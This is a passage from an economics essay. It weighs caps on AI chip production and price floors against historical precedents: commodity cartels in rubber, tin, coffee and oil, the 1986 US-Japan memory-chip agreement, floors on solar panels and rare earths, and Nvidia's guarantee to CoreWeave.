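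The company would still gain by using less energy for each FLOP, which is much of what the researchers want. That is a weakness for anyone trying to limit AI capabilities, because a company that halves its energy per FLOP can do twice as much computation with the same permits. It could also move chips from serving customers to training new models, which the cap doesn't cover.

### Lessons from carbon markets

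A different permit scheme would cap compute for training but not for inference. Christoph proposes it in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website that gives his own views. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes and limit the total compute available for them. Developers would need tradable permits for those runs. The regulator would rely on random audits and escalating penalties, and revenue from permit auctions could help poorer countries build the capacity to inspect AI systems.

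Christoph would also tie the number of permits a run needs to its risk. A run that normally needed 1,000 permits might need only 700 if independent evaluators found that the developer had strong safeguards, or 1,500 if they didn't. This gives companies a financial reason to invest in safety, which neither a plain cap nor a chip quota does. But if every developer qualified for the lower rate, the same permits would cover 43 per cent more compute, so the regulator would have to issue fewer of them to keep the cap as tight. Because the evaluators' judgements would be worth a lot of money, developers would press hard for favourable ones.

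Christoph bases the idea on the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005. Governments issued too many permits at first, and the price fell almost to zero by 2007. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. Subsidies for wind and solar power and a recession that cut industrial output also contributed to that fall. Christoph acknowledges that compute, unlike carbon dioxide, isn't harmful in itself, and that developers might split large runs to stay below the threshold.

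A government can guard against a price crash by setting an auction reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell a permit. California has done this since its first carbon auction in 2012, when the reserve price was $10 a tonne. Christoph doesn't propose a reserve price for compute permits, but one would be easy to add. It would be especially useful if companies could save permits for later years, because a slump might otherwise leave them with millions of cheap permits to use in the next boom.

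A reserve price is a kind of price floor, but it wouldn't protect chipmakers. Suppose the government auctions up to 5 million permits to make AI chips and won't sell any for less than $10,000. In a slump, producers would make only 2 million chips and sell them for $22,000 each, as with the $10,000 permit buyback described earlier. But instead of receiving $30 billion from the government for unused permits, they would pay it $20 billion for the permits they need. Their profit before fixed costs would be only $2 billion, compared with $8 billion with no policy.

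## Limits agreed between states: rubber, tin, coffee and oil

Tobacco and milk farmers kept to their quotas partly because courts and tax collectors could punish violations. A cap on AI chips would have to cover factories in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and probably China, and no single government has authority over them all. Producing countries have tried to limit the supply of several commodities by agreement under the same conditions. Some of these agreements held prices up for years, while others collapsed because producers outside the agreement expanded output, buyers resisted or the money ran out.

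### When cheating pays

Suppose five countries with identical costs split the 5-million-chip cap from the hypothetical market described earlier equally, so each has a quota of 1 million. Chips sell for $30,000, and each country's producers earn $17.5 billion a year before fixed costs. If one country secretly makes 1.85 million chips, the price falls to about $26,600 and its producers earn about $22.2 billion. Producers in each of the other four countries earn about $3.4 billion less.

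If they discover the cheating and abandon their quotas, total output returns to 8 million and each country earns only $6.4 billion. A country that thinks ahead will keep to its quota if

δⁿ ≥ (G − H) / (G − L)

G is the country's yearly profit from cheating, H its profit from honouring the quota, and L its profit after the agreement collapses. The others find out after n years, and δ is how much the country values a dollar of next year's profit compared with a dollar today. In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.3. If δ is 0.9, cheating pays only if it stays secret for at least 12 years. A government in a financial crisis might have a δ of 0.5, in which case two years of secrecy would be enough.

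Cheating is therefore less tempting than it looks if somebody is checking, and evidence from real cartels fits this. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of a wide range of studies, found that cheating sometimes ends a cartel, but that new producers and failure to adjust the agreement when conditions change are bigger threats. The average cartel lasts about five years, but Levenstein and Suslow note that many collapse quickly and many others last much longer.

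The example also assumes that members punish cheating by flooding the market. People who want a chip cap for safety reasons could hardly threaten to do that, since it would produce the growth in computing power they fear. Retaliation may not work well anyway. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a statistical study of international cartels, found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, though they may have retaliated because they were already in trouble. Cartels that had agreed in advance how to handle changes in demand lasted longer.

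### Rubber: the growers who stayed out

Rubber prices collapsed in 1920, and a British growers' association asked its members to cut output by 25 per cent. In too many countries, too few growers were willing to take part, so British growers asked their government to impose a limit. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*, written around the end of the 1920s, says that rubber was selling below cost and that estates were running out of money. The crisis may have been milder than that. Wueschner's *Herbert Hoover, Great Britain, and the Rubber Crisis, 1923-1926* reports that 46 of the 51 companies that supplied figures paid dividends in 1922.

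James Stevenson, an adviser to the Colonial Office, led a committee that at first opposed a limit because Dutch growers wouldn't join. The committee changed its mind in October 1922, and the Stevenson scheme began in Malaya and Ceylon the next month. These colonies exported roughly two-thirds of the world's rubber. British companies owned estates that produced 25 to 30 per cent of the rubber in the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), and they agreed to follow the limit voluntarily.

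Local committees assessed how much rubber each estate could produce. The estate could export 60 per cent of that amount at a low duty, but the duty became prohibitive if it exported more. Officials issued export coupons for the permitted amount, so they needed to watch only the rubber leaving the colony.

The permitted share changed every three months according to the London price. The target was 15 old pence a pound (240 old pence made one pound sterling), while growers' costs were about 10 pence, according to a parliamentary question (Hansard, 1926). The share rose by five percentage points in the next quarter if the price averaged at least 15 pence, or by ten if it averaged at least 18 pence. If the price was below 12 pence, the share fell.

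This formula reacted too slowly. American tyre makers had stopped buying rubber months ahead, which helped push the price below 12 pence in mid-1924, and the permitted share fell to 50 per cent by the end of the year. Manufacturers then began switching to a low-pressure tyre that needed about two pounds more rubber. The London price rose from 18 pence in January 1925 to 56 pence in June. Even if the share rose by ten points every quarter, returning from 50 per cent to full output would have taken five quarters.

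The United States used about three-quarters of this rubber, and Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, campaigned against the scheme. The newspaper report *War on Rubber Prices* describes how he asked Americans to use less rubber and discouraged banks from lending to the British growers. Foreign newspapers called him a hypocrite because after the war he had urged American farmers to limit their output.

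By June 1926 the price had fallen to 21 pence. The *Washington Post* had already credited Hoover in February, but Wueschner doubts that he had much effect. Tyre makers were using up their stocks, many motorists had bought spare tyres during the scare, and the British had allowed exports at the full assessed level since February. Frank and Musacchio report in *The International Natural Rubber Market, 1870-1930* that the new tyres also lasted nearly twice as long as the old ones. These tyres therefore raised demand for rubber at first and lowered it later.

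Dutch competition did more lasting damage. The British minister for the colonies told Parliament that output in the Dutch East Indies had grown, especially from local smallholders (Hansard, 1925). High prices encouraged much new planting there from 1925 to 1927, but rubber trees take at least five years to yield a commercial crop, so those trees couldn't have brought prices down in 1926. The extra Dutch rubber came from trees that growers had planted before the scheme or in its first months.

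In May 1927 the British cut exports to 60 per cent again, but the average New York price fell from 49 cents a pound in 1926 to 38 cents in 1927. Malaya and Ceylon now supplied only about half the world's rubber. Britain ended the scheme in November 1928. The trees planted during the boom matured in the Depression, and the price eventually fell to 3 cents, according to Time's *Foreign News*.

American attempts to find another source of rubber produced very little. Henry Ford obtained 2.5 million acres in Brazil and began planting in 1928, but leaf blight killed his trees, and the company sold out in 1945 at a loss of about $20 million. Harvey Firestone leased a million acres in Liberia, where his plantation succeeded but never met more than about 2 per cent of American demand during the Second World War. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026) recounts both ventures, as well as a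 1930 proposal by Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, to subsidise 400,000 acres of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. The government ignored the proposal as rubber prices collapsed. In 1942 Japan cut off 97 per cent of America's rubber supply.

A cap on AI chips could have the same weakness. Building a rival to TSMC would take many years, but a country outside the agreement that already had chip factories could increase their output immediately.

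### Tin: a floor without enough money

The tin agreements came closer than the rubber scheme to combining a cap with a price floor. From 1956 a council of producing and consuming countries set a floor and a ceiling for the price of tin. Its buffer stock manager bought tin when the price approached the floor and sold it when the price approached the ceiling. If buying alone couldn't hold the floor, the council could cap total exports during what *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)* calls a control period and divide the permitted tonnage among the producing members.

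In early 1982 the manager had to buy large quantities of tin to defend the price floor. The council cut members' exports by 15 per cent that spring and later by nearly 40 per cent, which left more of the market to producers outside the agreement. Bolivia stayed out of the Sixth Agreement, which began in July 1982, and Brazil's output roughly quadrupled between 1980 and 1985. By 1985 the producing members mined only a little over half of the tin outside the communist countries. Smugglers also carried tin out of member countries, and can makers were switching to aluminium.

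The manager kept buying, increasingly with borrowed money, until 24 October 1985, when he told the London Metal Exchange that he couldn't pay. The council defaulted on almost £900 million. The price of tin fell from about £8,900 a tonne to £5,500, and metal dealers and mining companies went bankrupt. Bolivia suffered more than any other country, although it wasn't a member of the council.

Defending a price floor with borrowed money is dangerous because the stock bought to support the price loses much of its value if the floor fails. A fall of about £3,400 a tonne would take £170 million off the value of 50,000 tonnes of tin, just when the lenders wanted their money back. English courts later held that member governments weren't liable for the International Tin Council's debts. If an international body promised a minimum price for AI chips, chipmakers would want to know which governments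 had to pay.

*The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concludes that commodity agreements need realistic prices and control of a large share of production. A high price reduces that share by encouraging production outside the agreement. Members lost market share for years before the default, but the price floor hid the loss by keeping the price steady.

### Coffee: buyers as police

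The coffee agreement dealt with outsiders much better. Its exporting members sold nearly all the coffee in world trade, and the main importing countries also belonged. From the early 1960s, whenever quotas were in force, each exporting country could ship only a set amount to the importing members.

Every shipment needed a certificate that showed where the coffee came from. Customs officers in importing countries turned away members' coffee that arrived without one, and those countries could limit purchases from countries outside the agreement. The Senate Finance Committee explained that the certificates let the coffee organisation check exports and detect quota violations. The organisation could subtract any excess from a country's later quotas. Exporting governments therefore didn't have to trust their rivals' figures, because importing countries kept separate records.

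Importing countries were helping to raise the price of their own coffee. The American government accepted this largely because it feared that falling coffee prices would make Latin America poorer and more open to communism. A government that feared advanced AI might similarly accept expensive chips, but only while that fear lasted.

According to the World Bank, coffee quotas kept prices fairly stable from October 1980, despite large swings in production. Foli (2015), in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*, judges that none of the agreements stabilised prices over an extended period. The two assessments differ partly because they cover different periods. Quotas could keep surplus coffee off the market in good years, but they couldn't supply more coffee after a frost, and members suspended them when prices were high. For example, quotas weren't in force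 when frost in Brazil caused a huge price rise in the mid-1970s.

The coffee agreement had two weaknesses that grew worse during the 1980s. Exporters could sell unlimited coffee to countries outside the agreement, so they sold their surplus there at large discounts. This annoyed the importing members, who were paying the full price, and some of the cheap coffee returned to their markets with false papers. The quotas also followed an older pattern of trade, although consumers had come to prefer mild arabica coffees. Exporters of mild coffee couldn't ship enough to meet demand, and Brazil, the largest producer, refused to give up any of its share.

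Members failed to agree on new quotas in 1989. That July the German coffee trader Bernhard Rothfos described the agreement as "unable to adapt to changing market conditions", according to Global Coffee Report's *Information central*. The average price on the coffee organisation's index fell from about $1.16 a pound in 1988 to 53 cents in 1992, the lowest in twenty years. Some exporters had presumably expected to gain more from selling freely than they would lose from lower prices.

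A dispute like the one over coffee types would be even harder to avoid with AI chips, because chip designers replace their products every year or two, while coffee drinkers' tastes changed over decades. If quotas were based on companies' sales in the year of the agreement, a firm with a better design would soon have a quota too small to meet demand, as the growers of mild coffee did.

### Oil in Texas: troops, then paperwork

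A production limit can work badly even within one state, as it did in Texas, which produced about two-fifths of American oil in the early 1930s. Drillers discovered the East Texas field in October 1930, and by the following June it was producing over 300,000 barrels a day. The price fell as low as 10 cents a barrel, and some illegal oil sold for 3 cents. The Texas Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator, tried to limit production. Some drillers defied it, while others asked courts to suspend its orders, and these cases could take up to two years to resolve.

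In August 1931 Governor Ross Sterling closed the East Texas oil field and sent in the National Guard. The field reopened on 5 September with a limit of 400,000 barrels a day and 225 barrels per well. The price jumped almost overnight from 2 cents to 85 cents, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*. But many small producers had reason to distrust the limits. Sterling was an oilman, and Jacob Wolters, the general in charge of the troops, was a lawyer for a large oil company when he died, according to Stephen F. Austin State University's *The general restored order in East Texas field*.

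A limit on each well gave owners a reason to drill more. At 225 barrels a day each, about 1,800 wells would reach the limit for the whole field. By the end of 1932 there were 9,300 wells, which could have produced about 2.1 million barrels a day under the same rule.

Producers smuggled "hot oil", oil produced above the legal limit, across state lines even while the troops were there. A federal judge ended martial law in February 1932, and the Supreme Court later upheld the ruling. The commission then had to rely on poorly qualified inspectors, whom producers could intimidate. At first it couldn't admit that it was trying to raise prices, because the Texas legislature had forbidden it to base limits on market demand. The commission gained that power only in late 1932.

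The federal government succeeded by controlling transport. In 1933 it banned shipments of hot oil between states, but the Supreme Court struck the ban down. According to the historical account *Connally Hot Oil Act of 1935*, Congress passed a new version, the Connally Act, on 22 February 1935. Anyone who knowingly shipped hot oil out of the state now risked a fine of up to $2,000, six months in prison and the loss of the oil. Federal officers no longer had to guard thousands of wells, because most oil had to leave Texas by pipeline, rail or ship to reach its buyers.

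Crude oil had already recovered to about $1 a barrel by late 1933, before the act, so the act helped to maintain the price rather than restore it. Congress had also taxed imported oil in 1932, which kept foreign producers from taking advantage of the limits. Many producers also had a selfish reason to support some restraint, because uncontrolled pumping lowered the pressure underground and left some oil unrecoverable. AI chipmakers lack this incentive, since making fewer chips this year doesn't make it any easier to produce them later.

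### OPEC: how to measure compliance

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has limited its members' output with quotas since 1982. In the early 2020s, its 13 members produced about 40 per cent of the world's crude oil, and Saudi Arabia alone produced about 13 per cent, according to the Cato Institute's *OPEC Theater*. OPEC checks compliance largely against outside estimates of production. It can't fine a member that exceeds its quota.

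Between 1982 and 2009, OPEC's total output exceeded its total quota in nearly every month. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Colgan ran four statistical tests and found that membership had little or no effect on how much oil countries produced. *OPEC Paper Tiger*, a Council on Foreign Relations review of his work, considers the overproduction weak evidence of this, because OPEC could set quotas low, expecting members to exceed them. The review is more convinced by his finding that quotas were very poor predictors of month-to-month changes in a country's production.

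Other economists have found strong evidence of cooperation within OPEC, although they warn that the usual tests can't easily distinguish a cartel from ordinary competition. One reason is that countries sometimes comply by accident. Sanctions, strikes and wars can push a member below its quota, and other members usually make up the difference, according to *An Estimation of the Drivers Behind OPEC's Quota Decisions* (2018). Declining oil fields can have the same effect. Mexico, which isn't in OPEC, joined its production cuts in 2017, but output from Mexico's giant Cantarell field had been shrinking since 2004, at one point by nearly 14 per cent a year, according to the Cato Institute (2023). A chip inspector would face the same problem, since a factory might stay below its quota only because it was short of memory.

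The nearest thing OPEC has to a penalty is Saudi Arabia's ability to raise output and push down the price. Saudi Arabia cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 3 million in mid-1985, while other members kept exceeding their quotas. It then raised output again, and the price of oil roughly halved in 1986. Griffin and Xiong (1997), in *The Incentive to Cheat*, calculated what different strategies would earn and concluded that Saudi Arabia did best by punishing cheats. It could do so only because its oil was cheap to produce and it had a lot of spare capacity.

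Members also tend to comply with quotas when they cannot produce more. A study of 1995 to 2007 suggests that in good times countries stayed near their quotas because they were already pumping all they could, and that the quotas mattered mostly in bad times. AI chip production in 2026 resembles oil production in good times. If governments agreed on a cap near current output, a few years of perfect compliance would be weak evidence of what would happen once new factories opened.

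### How AI chips compare

These agreements worked best when a few producers controlled nearly all the supply, buyers had few substitutes, new producers needed a long time to start production, and importers helped enforce the limit. AI chips meet some of these conditions better than any of the four commodities did.

| Condition | Evidence from commodities | AI chips in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
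| Few producers | Texas had thousands of wells, and tin's members controlled too little of the supply | Very favourable: TSMC makes most advanced chips, and three firms make HBM |
| No quick substitute | Tyres came to last longer, and can makers switched to aluminium | Mixed: nothing replaces the chips, but better algorithms need fewer of them |
| Slow entry | Rubber trees took years to mature, but Dutch growers already had some | Favourable against newcomers, less so against existing factories outside the cap |
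| Buyers who help to enforce | Coffee importers rejected uncertified shipments, while the main rubber importer fought the limit | Uncertain: the largest buyers want more chips, but their governments might cooperate |

China is the most obvious candidate to undercut a cap, as the Dutch rubber growers did. It already makes AI chips, though far fewer than TSMC. A cap that left China out could still work for a few years, as the Stevenson scheme did, but the higher prices would fund Chinese competitors.

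Much also depends on the United States, which is the largest market for AI chips, as it was for rubber and coffee. It had no say in the rubber limit and got nothing in return for higher prices, whereas it had a vote in the coffee agreement and a political reason to cooperate. American customs officers could refuse AI chips that arrived without a production certificate, much as they refused uncertified coffee. This would probably be easier with chips, because a few cloud companies buy most of them and would find it hard to hide large purchases. Smaller buyers would be harder to police, since people already smuggle AI chips past export controls.

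Even if buyers cooperated, members would have to keep revising the limit, and coffee's importers and exporters eventually couldn't agree on how to revise theirs. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, either the United States or China could block a revision to win concessions on something else. Negotiators could reduce this risk by writing a formula for adjusting the limit into the treaty, but the Stevenson scheme's formula was still restricting the supply of rubber when the price had tripled.

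## Minimum prices for memory chips, solar panels and minerals

The closest precedent for a price floor on AI chips is the 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan on minimum prices for memory chips. The Japanese government had no other good way to keep prices up, so it soon pressed companies to make fewer chips, although the agreement set no legal cap on production. Governments have since set floors for solar panels and rare earths, and Nvidia has promised to buy computing capacity that one of its customers can't sell.

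### Why the United States wanted a floor

By the early 1980s, Japanese companies had taken a large share of the market for DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers. Then computer sales slowed. Between early 1984 and mid-1985, the price of a 256-kilobit DRAM chip fell from $31 to $3 (Irwin 1996, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*). Intel, Motorola and several other American companies stopped making DRAM, and Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American companies still selling it to other firms.

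American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, which in this dispute meant selling chips abroad for less than they cost to make. The case was weaker than it looked, because Japan's share of American DRAM purchases had fallen from 29 per cent in 1983 to under 14 per cent in 1985, and Japanese chipmakers were losing money and laying off workers too.

Selling below cost can also be normal in this industry. A factory produces many faulty chips at first and fewer as its staff gain experience, so a company may price a new chip below its current cost to build up volume. Flamm (1993) modelled the life of a memory chip in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* and found that its price would drop below the usual measures of cost for a while even if no company was trying to ruin a competitor. Staff at the FTC, the American competition regulator, argued that Japan's home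 market was competitive and that officials should compare export prices with prices there instead of with a calculated cost.

The Commerce Department used calculated costs anyway. In March 1986 it announced that fair prices for the newer DRAM chips would be about 40 per cent higher on average than Japanese firms' prices. Import duties of that size would have followed, so Japan had a strong reason to settle. It offered a price floor on exports to the United States alone. American chipmakers rejected the offer because Japanese firms could have kept selling cheaply everywhere else, and American computer makers would have paid more for memory than their foreign competitors.

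The two governments signed a five-year agreement that September. The text is in *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States of America* (1986), a document of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) would monitor companies' costs and export prices and take "appropriate actions" to stop sales in the United States below a "company-specific fair value". For sales in other countries, Japan promised only monitoring, and the two sides soon disagreed about what that meant. The agreement hardly mentions supply, except to state that neither government intended to encourage "inordinate increases" in production capacity.

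### A separate floor for each company

The floors covered DRAM and EPROMs, a type of memory chip that keeps its contents when the power is off. Each quarter, Japanese manufacturers reported their costs to the Commerce Department, which then set a minimum price, called the foreign market value, for each company's sales to the United States. The department set separate floors so that efficient companies could still undercut inefficient ones.

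The method had a built-in delay. Flamm explains that a company's floor for one quarter was essentially its projected cost for the previous quarter, and that the projection started from its actual cost in the quarter before that. This would matter little for wheat, but the cost of a new memory chip falls quickly. If cost falls by a fraction g each quarter and the floor is n quarters out of date, then

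floor ÷ current cost = 1 / (1 − g)ⁿ

If costs fall by 10 per cent a quarter, a price floor based on last quarter's costs is 11 per cent above current cost, and one based on costs from two quarters ago is 23 per cent above it. A company that had just made its factory more efficient could not pass the saving on to American buyers until the floor was updated.

The first price floors were much too high. The American price of a 256-kilobit chip had almost doubled by late September 1986. Irwin blames old production data, while GAO's *Observations on the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement* (1987) says Japanese manufacturers had at first refused to provide cost data. American electronics firms quickly found cheaper chips abroad, and a spokesman for one of them doubted that anyone had ever bought chips at the official price. The Commerce Department lowered the floors the next quarter, and by late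 1987 they were close to the costs that companies reported.

Until then, smuggling was easy. Traders bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them over the border. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 a chip was worth $50,000 a trip.

### How MITI reduced output

MITI found it easier to raise export prices by reducing the number of chips that left Japan than by checking the price of every sale. It had no legal power to order production cuts, so it surveyed manufacturers and large buyers each quarter, published a forecast of supply and demand, and expected companies to bring their output roughly into line. *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), the report of a GATT panel that heard a European complaint about the agreement, describes this system as Japan explained it. Japan stressed that the forecasts weren't binding and that nobody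 allocated production to particular companies, since Japanese law forbade manufacturers to conspire over output.

MITI also tightened export licensing in January 1987, requiring a licence for shipments worth more than 50,000 yen, down from 1 million yen. Applications almost doubled, and some took months to process. Japan told the panel that MITI never refused a licence because of a low price, but Irwin notes that companies that ignored MITI's advice could face unexpected delays.

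Many companies ignored it at first. In February 1987 MITI recommended a 10 per cent cut in output, and the American chipmakers' association accused the ministry of creating "artificial shortages". The association wanted Japanese companies to charge more without selling less, which was hardly possible while demand was weak. Clyde Prestowitz, who worked on the dispute at the Commerce Department, later wrote that the United States had in effect asked Japan to organise a cartel.

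The American government enforced the agreement with a sting operation and tariffs. In March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of Oki Electric into selling chips below the floor in Hong Kong, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. In April President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The tariffs on $135 million of these goods were a response to cheap chip sales in other countries, and the rest were a response to American companies' poor sales in Japan. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, because the tariffs showed Japanese companies that they had better cooperate. By November chip prices in other countries had risen enough for the United States to lift the tariffs it had imposed over cheap sales there.

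European buyers were paying more because of an agreement that Europe hadn't signed. SUNS (1988), a Geneva trade bulletin, reported that the GATT panel had ruled that year that Japan broke a rule against export restrictions through its requests to exporters, its price monitoring and its use of forecasts to guide production. Japan had called the requests voluntary. In March 1989 it told GATT that it would collect price data for these markets only after chips had left the country (Raghavan, 1989). The European Community negotiated its own minimum price with Japan the same year.

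### The shortage of 1988

Computer sales recovered in late 1987, and by early 1988 American and European companies couldn't get enough DRAM. Memory prices normally fall every year, but a 256-kilobit chip that cost about $2.20 at the end of 1986 cost $3.50 two years later. Prices for immediate delivery roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988.

The price floors didn't directly cause the shortage, because DRAM sold in the United States for well above them from late 1987 to late 1989. But the agreement may have caused it indirectly. MITI had pressed companies, reportedly into 1988, to limit new factories as well as output, and any capacity left unbuilt in 1987 couldn't add to supply in 1988.

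Companies also had their own reasons for caution. A Hitachi spokesman said in December 1987 that the company had invested too much before the last slump and wouldn't do so again, according to the newspaper report *Japanese rein in chip output*. Flamm adds that manufacturers may have underestimated demand and had more trouble than expected reducing the share of faulty chips. William Finan, a former Commerce Department official, told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the agreement had not seriously disrupted supplies.

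EPROMs had the same kind of price floors, but their prices didn't rise sharply. Several American companies had kept making EPROMs, and Japanese firms had a much smaller share of that market. This suggests that a floor does more damage when nearly all the supply comes from a few companies that follow the same guidance.

Those companies may have started colluding as well. When demand weakened in 1989, prices were still far above the floors, so the companies could have cut them to use their idle capacity. Instead NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Mitsubishi announced production cuts. Someone who had attended private meetings of managers from the large Japanese chipmakers told Flamm that each manager had a printout of every company's output and capacity, and that no government officials were there. One executive told an American official that the firms had "moved from competing for market share to market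 sharing".

American chipmakers thought Japanese companies had planned this all along, and that they had sold below cost to drive out competitors and were now profiting from it. They pointed out that Japanese firms had coordinated production cuts in 1985, before the agreement. Flamm replies that those cuts followed pressure from Japanese politicians worried about American complaints. When three companies tried to hold back output without such pressure in 1981, two rivals expanded and the attempt failed. He concludes that the agreement at least helped companies learn to cooperate. His evidence about the meetings is only anecdotal, but his account fits the timing better than the chipmakers' does.

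A regulator of AI chips could repeat this mistake with the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. To set quotas or cost-based floors, it would need detailed figures on each firm's output, capacity and costs. If the firms saw one another's figures, they could hold production below the legal cap.

The floors began to restrict sales only in 1990, when the market price of 256-kilobit chips fell below them. Some Japanese companies could no longer sell these chips in the United States and cut production sharply. By then buyers were moving to chips with four times the capacity.

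### Who gained

Japanese chipmakers gained most. They earned about $1.2 billion on one-megabit DRAM alone in 1988, according to market analysts cited by Irwin. In *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (1994), Baldwin says that the floor guaranteed unusually high profits to memory producers, about 90 per cent of them Japanese. The floor didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese electronics firms also got cheaper memory than their foreign rivals. Baldwin had argued in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (1990) that the floor raised prices worldwide and forced companies to reduce capacity.

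Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAM provided up to 60 per cent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988. But none of the American companies that had left the business came back. Motorola bought unfinished chips from Toshiba, assembled them in Malaysia and shipped them to the United States, which avoided the price floor. Seven American firms planned a joint venture to make DRAM, but it collapsed in January 1990 because other computer companies wouldn't commit to buying its chips.

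By one rough estimate, the agreement gained American chipmakers $260 million a year and foreign chipmakers $835 million, and cost American buyers $1.2 billion. Foreign companies therefore received about three-quarters of the producers' gains. Another rough calculation suggests that computer makers lost one job for every job the agreement saved in DRAM.

American chipmakers had wanted protection from Japan, but high prices also helped the South Korean companies that became Japan's strongest competitors. The agreement didn't cover Samsung, Goldstar or Hyundai, which were just entering the business, and Irwin says that higher DRAM prices accelerated their entry. The memory businesses of Hyundai and Goldstar later merged to form SK Hynix. Today's three main HBM producers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, therefore all benefited from the 1986 floors in their early years.

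American computer companies took until 1989 to organise against the price floors. They reached a compromise with the chipmakers in 1990, and the new agreement of 1991 left the floors out. *Flawed Policy*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a later book by Flamm, summarises his conclusion that American officials had mistaken sensible early pricing for an attack on competitors and had unintentionally encouraged a cartel.

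### Solar panels: a floor with a volume limit

The European Union set a more explicit price floor and supply cap for Chinese solar panels. In August 2013 it accepted an offer from Chinese exporters to charge at least €0.56 per watt and to sell no more than about 7 gigawatts of panels a year on those terms. Exporters who stayed outside the arrangement, or sold more than the limit, paid duties averaging nearly 48 per cent. The exporters kept the extra money from the higher price, which would have gone to European governments if the EU had charged a duty instead.

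Officials adjusted the floor according to an index of international panel prices. The floor fell to €0.53 in 2014 and returned to €0.56 in 2015, apparently because the euro had weakened. Panels kept getting cheaper to make, which widened the gap between the floor and the world price and increased the reward for cheating.

An exporter could invoice a customer for €0.56 a watt and return part of the money separately. In 2015 the European Commission expelled three companies, Canadian Solar, ReneSola and ET Solar, for breaking the rules. The problems included unreported benefits to customers and sales of other goods to the same customers, which made it hard to tell what those customers had really paid for the panels. Other large manufacturers left voluntarily and supplied Europe from factories outside China. The EU extended its duties to some panels shipped through Taiwan and Malaysia, then ended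 the measures altogether in September 2018.

The volume limit was much easier to check than the price. Customs officers can count panels, but an invoice doesn't show what else the seller has promised the buyer.

### Polysilicon: paying rivals to close

By 2025, China's factories could make roughly twice as much polysilicon, the refined silicon in solar panels, as the world needed. Prices fell to about 35 yuan a kilogram in the middle of the year, below most producers' costs. The government began a campaign against ruinous competition and proposed stricter rules against selling below cost. Like the American price floors of 1986, these rules set each company's minimum price at its own cost. By autumn, polysilicon sold for more than 50 yuan a kilogram.

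The largest producers also planned to buy out weaker competitors and close their factories. In December 2025 they set up a joint company in Beijing with registered capital of 3 billion yuan. The plan had the same purpose as paying farmers to idle their land, except that the remaining producers would fund it and recover the money through higher prices.

In January 2026 China's competition regulator summoned polysilicon producers and told them not to agree on capacity, output or prices, and polysilicon futures fell. Another part of the government wanted less production, but the regulator objected to the most obvious way to achieve it, an agreement among producers. The Reagan administration had a similar conflict in 1982, when Commerce officials warned Japan about its exports to the United States and, a few months later, the Justice Department investigated Japanese firms for conspiring to raise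 U.S. prices.

### Rare earths: a floor that the public pays for

The American government chose a different kind of floor for MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, in California. In July 2025 the Defense Department guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, a material used in powerful magnets. China dominates the market, and the price at the time was roughly $60. The department pays the difference whenever the market price is below $110. Once the company's new magnet factory is running, the company will give the department 30 per cent of any excess above $110.

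This deficiency payment avoids most of the problems of the memory and solar floors. Buyers pay the market price, so they have no reason to smuggle, and the government has to audit only one company. At a market price of $60 a kilogram, the government would pay $50 million for every thousand tonnes. Unlike a supply cap, the payment is meant to get MP Materials to produce more.

A similar promise to AI chipmakers would cost far more. If the government guaranteed today's prices and market prices then fell by 10 per cent, it would owe Nvidia nearly $11 billion on one quarter's data-centre sales.

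Plans for other minerals have moved towards floors that buyers would pay for. In January 2026 President Trump told his trade negotiators to consider minimum prices for imported critical minerals. The next month Vice President Vance proposed a trading bloc whose members would set reference prices for each stage of production and use adjustable tariffs to stop imports from undercutting them. The bloc would cost the government nothing directly, but factories inside it would pay more for minerals than factories outside it, much as American computer makers did for memory in 1986.

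### Nvidia's guarantee to CoreWeave

A company can also provide a guarantee. CoreWeave is a cloud company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them to AI developers. In September 2025 it disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to buy any of CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until April 2032. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion.

The agreement guarantees CoreWeave a buyer, which isn't quite the same as a minimum price for everything it sells. It should still reassure lenders. The consultancy BCG says data-centre companies pay high interest rates partly because nobody knows what their chips will be worth in a few years or what rent they will earn. If CoreWeave can borrow more cheaply, it can buy more chips from Nvidia.

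If demand for AI collapsed, Nvidia might have to pay for CoreWeave's unsold capacity just as its own sales were falling. The International Tin Council had a similar problem when it had to keep buying tin in a falling market, but it could store the metal, whereas unused computing time is lost.

Guarantees like this also make a production cap harder to design, because they encourage investment in data centres and might push demand for chips above what the government expected. If the government also set a minimum chip price, Nvidia could use a similar guarantee as a hidden discount, by charging a cloud company the legal minimum for its chips and then agreeing to rent some of them back on generous terms.

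### Which price would an AI floor cover?

A government could try to copy the 1986 method and base a price floor on each chipmaker's costs. This would have little effect on Nvidia, because it sells its products for about four times their direct cost. Even if the floor included research and other overheads, it would probably be far below the market price. A floor would matter more to memory makers, whose prices have often fallen below cost in slumps, though not in 2026.

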